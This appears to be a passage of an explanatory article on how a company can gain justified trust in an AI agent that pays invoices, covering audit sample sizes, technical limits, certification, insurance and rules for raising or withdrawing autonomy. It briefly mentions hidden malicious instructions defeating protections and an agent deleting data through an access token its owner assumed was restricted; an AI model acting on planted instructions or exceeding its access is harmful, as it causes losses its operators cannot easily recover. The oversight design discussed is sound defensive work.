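A clean record is weak evidence that an agent doesn't make rare, severe errors. Suppose the agent pays $80,000 to a criminal once in every 10,000 invoices. A sample of 299 invoices has a 3% chance of containing one of these payments. Such payments cost the company an average of $8 per invoice, compared with five cents for a $5 overpayment on one invoice in 100.

The company would have to check 29,956 invoices, about two and a half years' worth, to claim a rate of at most one in 10,000. By then the vendor would almost certainly have changed the model. Fraudsters also change their methods when they find a weakness, so past invoices are a poor guide to future attacks. The company can test the agent on invented frauds, but only those its staff can imagine. For errors like these, it needs some other basis for trust.

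### Four bases for trust

A company can base its trust on personal experience, audited records, technical limits or guarantees from outside:

| Basis | Strongest case | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Personal experience | Users know the work and notice things that nobody thought to measure | They don't learn of errors they missed |
| Audited records | They measure the error rate on the company's own work | Staff time, which the company must spend again after major changes |
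| Technical limits | They work even against errors nobody has seen before | They block some useful actions and need maintenance |
| Outside guarantees | They draw on evidence from many companies, or pay for losses | Fees, exclusions and dependence on the guarantor |

Vorwerck gives examples of trust based on users' own experience. Chad Kunsman, an engineer at the business-software company Gusto, lets Claude Code's automated check decide most actions, partly because its interventions have made sense to him. He still approves each action by hand when he works on live infrastructure. Evan Magnussen, at the healthcare technology company Garner Health, does not let the check approve messages to other people.

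These users match their trust to the task, as Lee and See recommend, but the article is publicity for Anthropic's product. Experience can also mislead a careful user. For example, a clerk who approved the glove payment would remember it as a success until somebody counted the boxes. Experience is most useful for deciding what to audit and which actions to keep under manual approval.

The 140 error-free briefs in Lijo's 2026 experiment are an example of an audited record. They support the claim that the error rate for briefs of that kind is at most 2.1%. Gusto's staff found that the automated check had blocked something in about 10% of sessions since mid-May 2026. That figure cannot support a similar claim, because it measures how often the check intervened, not how many harmful actions it allowed.

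Technical limits are the best protection against rare, severe errors. Nuro's engineers forbid the most dangerous commands, such as deleting a folder and everything in it. Gusto sends its agents' requests to outside tools through a system that restricts what they can do. Anthropic warns that even several layers of protection may not stop hidden malicious instructions, and advises customers to choose carefully which tools, data and environments they give an agent. A company also needs to test that its limits work, because staff may rely on one that doesn't exist. PocketOS's founder, for example, wrongly assumed that his access token could not delete data.

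Lee and See note that people trust an engineer they have never met because of the education and regulation behind the title. The certificates that Feng and colleagues proposed in 2025 would give agents a similar outside guarantee. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) suggests giving agents with a safety certification or a high enough reputation score standing permission for routine, reversible tasks. But Anthropic says that developers test their agents by their own methods, without independent verification, so certifiers would first need common tests. A certificate for a product also wouldn't show that the invoice company had set it up properly.

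A warranty or insurance policy can pay for errors that nobody prevented. Insurers could also learn about errors too rare for one company to measure. If a severe fraud succeeds once in 100,000 invoices, a company that pays 12,000 invoices a year would see one such fraud about every eight years, while an insurer covering 100 such companies would see about 12 a year. However, if all 100 companies use the same model, one new attack could hit them together, which makes the risk hard to price. Insurance also leaves the error rate unchanged, and a policy may exclude the failure that occurs.

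The invoice company could rely on an audited record for small, recoverable payments. It should keep technical limits on new bank accounts and large amounts, however good the record becomes. Insurance makes sense for losses that could still occur and that the company could not easily absorb.

### Deciding when to supervise less

Capability alone does not justify giving an agent more freedom. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) ties an agent's level of autonomy to how much accountability an organisation is willing to accept. It describes five levels, from "hands on" to "mind off", and expects most agents to stay within the lowest three. An agent that saves code under version control can have more freedom than one that controls a chemical plant, because people can undo the coding agent's mistakes.

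*The Digital Apprentice* (Weber and Taneja, 2026) proposes rules for moving an agent between four levels of autonomy, separately for each skill. The agent starts by observing, then drafts work in isolation, then produces work that a person must approve, and finally acts alone under monitoring. To move up to either of the last two levels, it must need fewer corrections than three review periods earlier, and fewer than a fixed limit. A person must also authorise the change. The system moves the agent down automatically if corrections rise too far or its work becomes too unfamiliar.

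Moving down should be easier than moving up, because trusting an agent too much usually does more harm than trusting it too little. The proposed rule that an agent advances when its correction rate falls needs changing, because an agent that needed no corrections from the start would never advance. A fixed standard, such as 299 correct invoices, avoids this problem.

Weber and Taneja also note that the number of corrections may fall because the reviewer has stopped checking, and they recommend planting test cases to find out. Their small pilot used an AI judge to measure the quality of an agent's answers, so it doesn't show whether the promotion rules reduce errors in practice.

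*Soei* (2026), a framework for coding agents, adds a similar rule for withdrawing autonomy. It would demote an agent automatically if tests or live results crossed a threshold, for example after a model upgrade. The invoice company might adopt these rules:

| What happens | What the company does |
|---|---|
| 299 random invoices of one type are all correct | Adler may let the agent pay that type alone, up to $5,000 and only to known accounts |
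| A monthly audit of 50 such invoices finds two or more errors | The clerk approves every invoice of that type again |
| The agent pays the wrong account once | The company suspends its payments until somebody finds the cause |
| The vendor changes the model or a tool | The clerk approves every payment until the agent passes the saved invoices and a new audit |
| The clerk misses most of the planted errors | The company repeats its recent audits with another reviewer |

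If the agent's error rate rises to 4%, the monthly audit has a 60% chance of triggering the rule in the first month and an 84% chance within two. If the rate stays at 1%, the audit has a 9% chance each month of raising a false alarm, which leads only to some extra checking.

Before reducing supervision again, the company should find and fix the cause of the errors, then run a new audit. Until then, it can limit the extra supervision to the affected work. If all the errors came from one supplier's new invoice layout, the clerk needs to approve only that supplier's invoices.

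New limits must also cover payments already in the queue. Shajari describes a system that authorises a trading order, then holds it until after the agent's trading limit has fallen. If the system checks only the original permission, it will carry out a trade that the agent is no longer allowed to make. The same problem can occur if the invoice agent schedules payments a day ahead, so the bank connection should check each payment against the current rules just before sending it.
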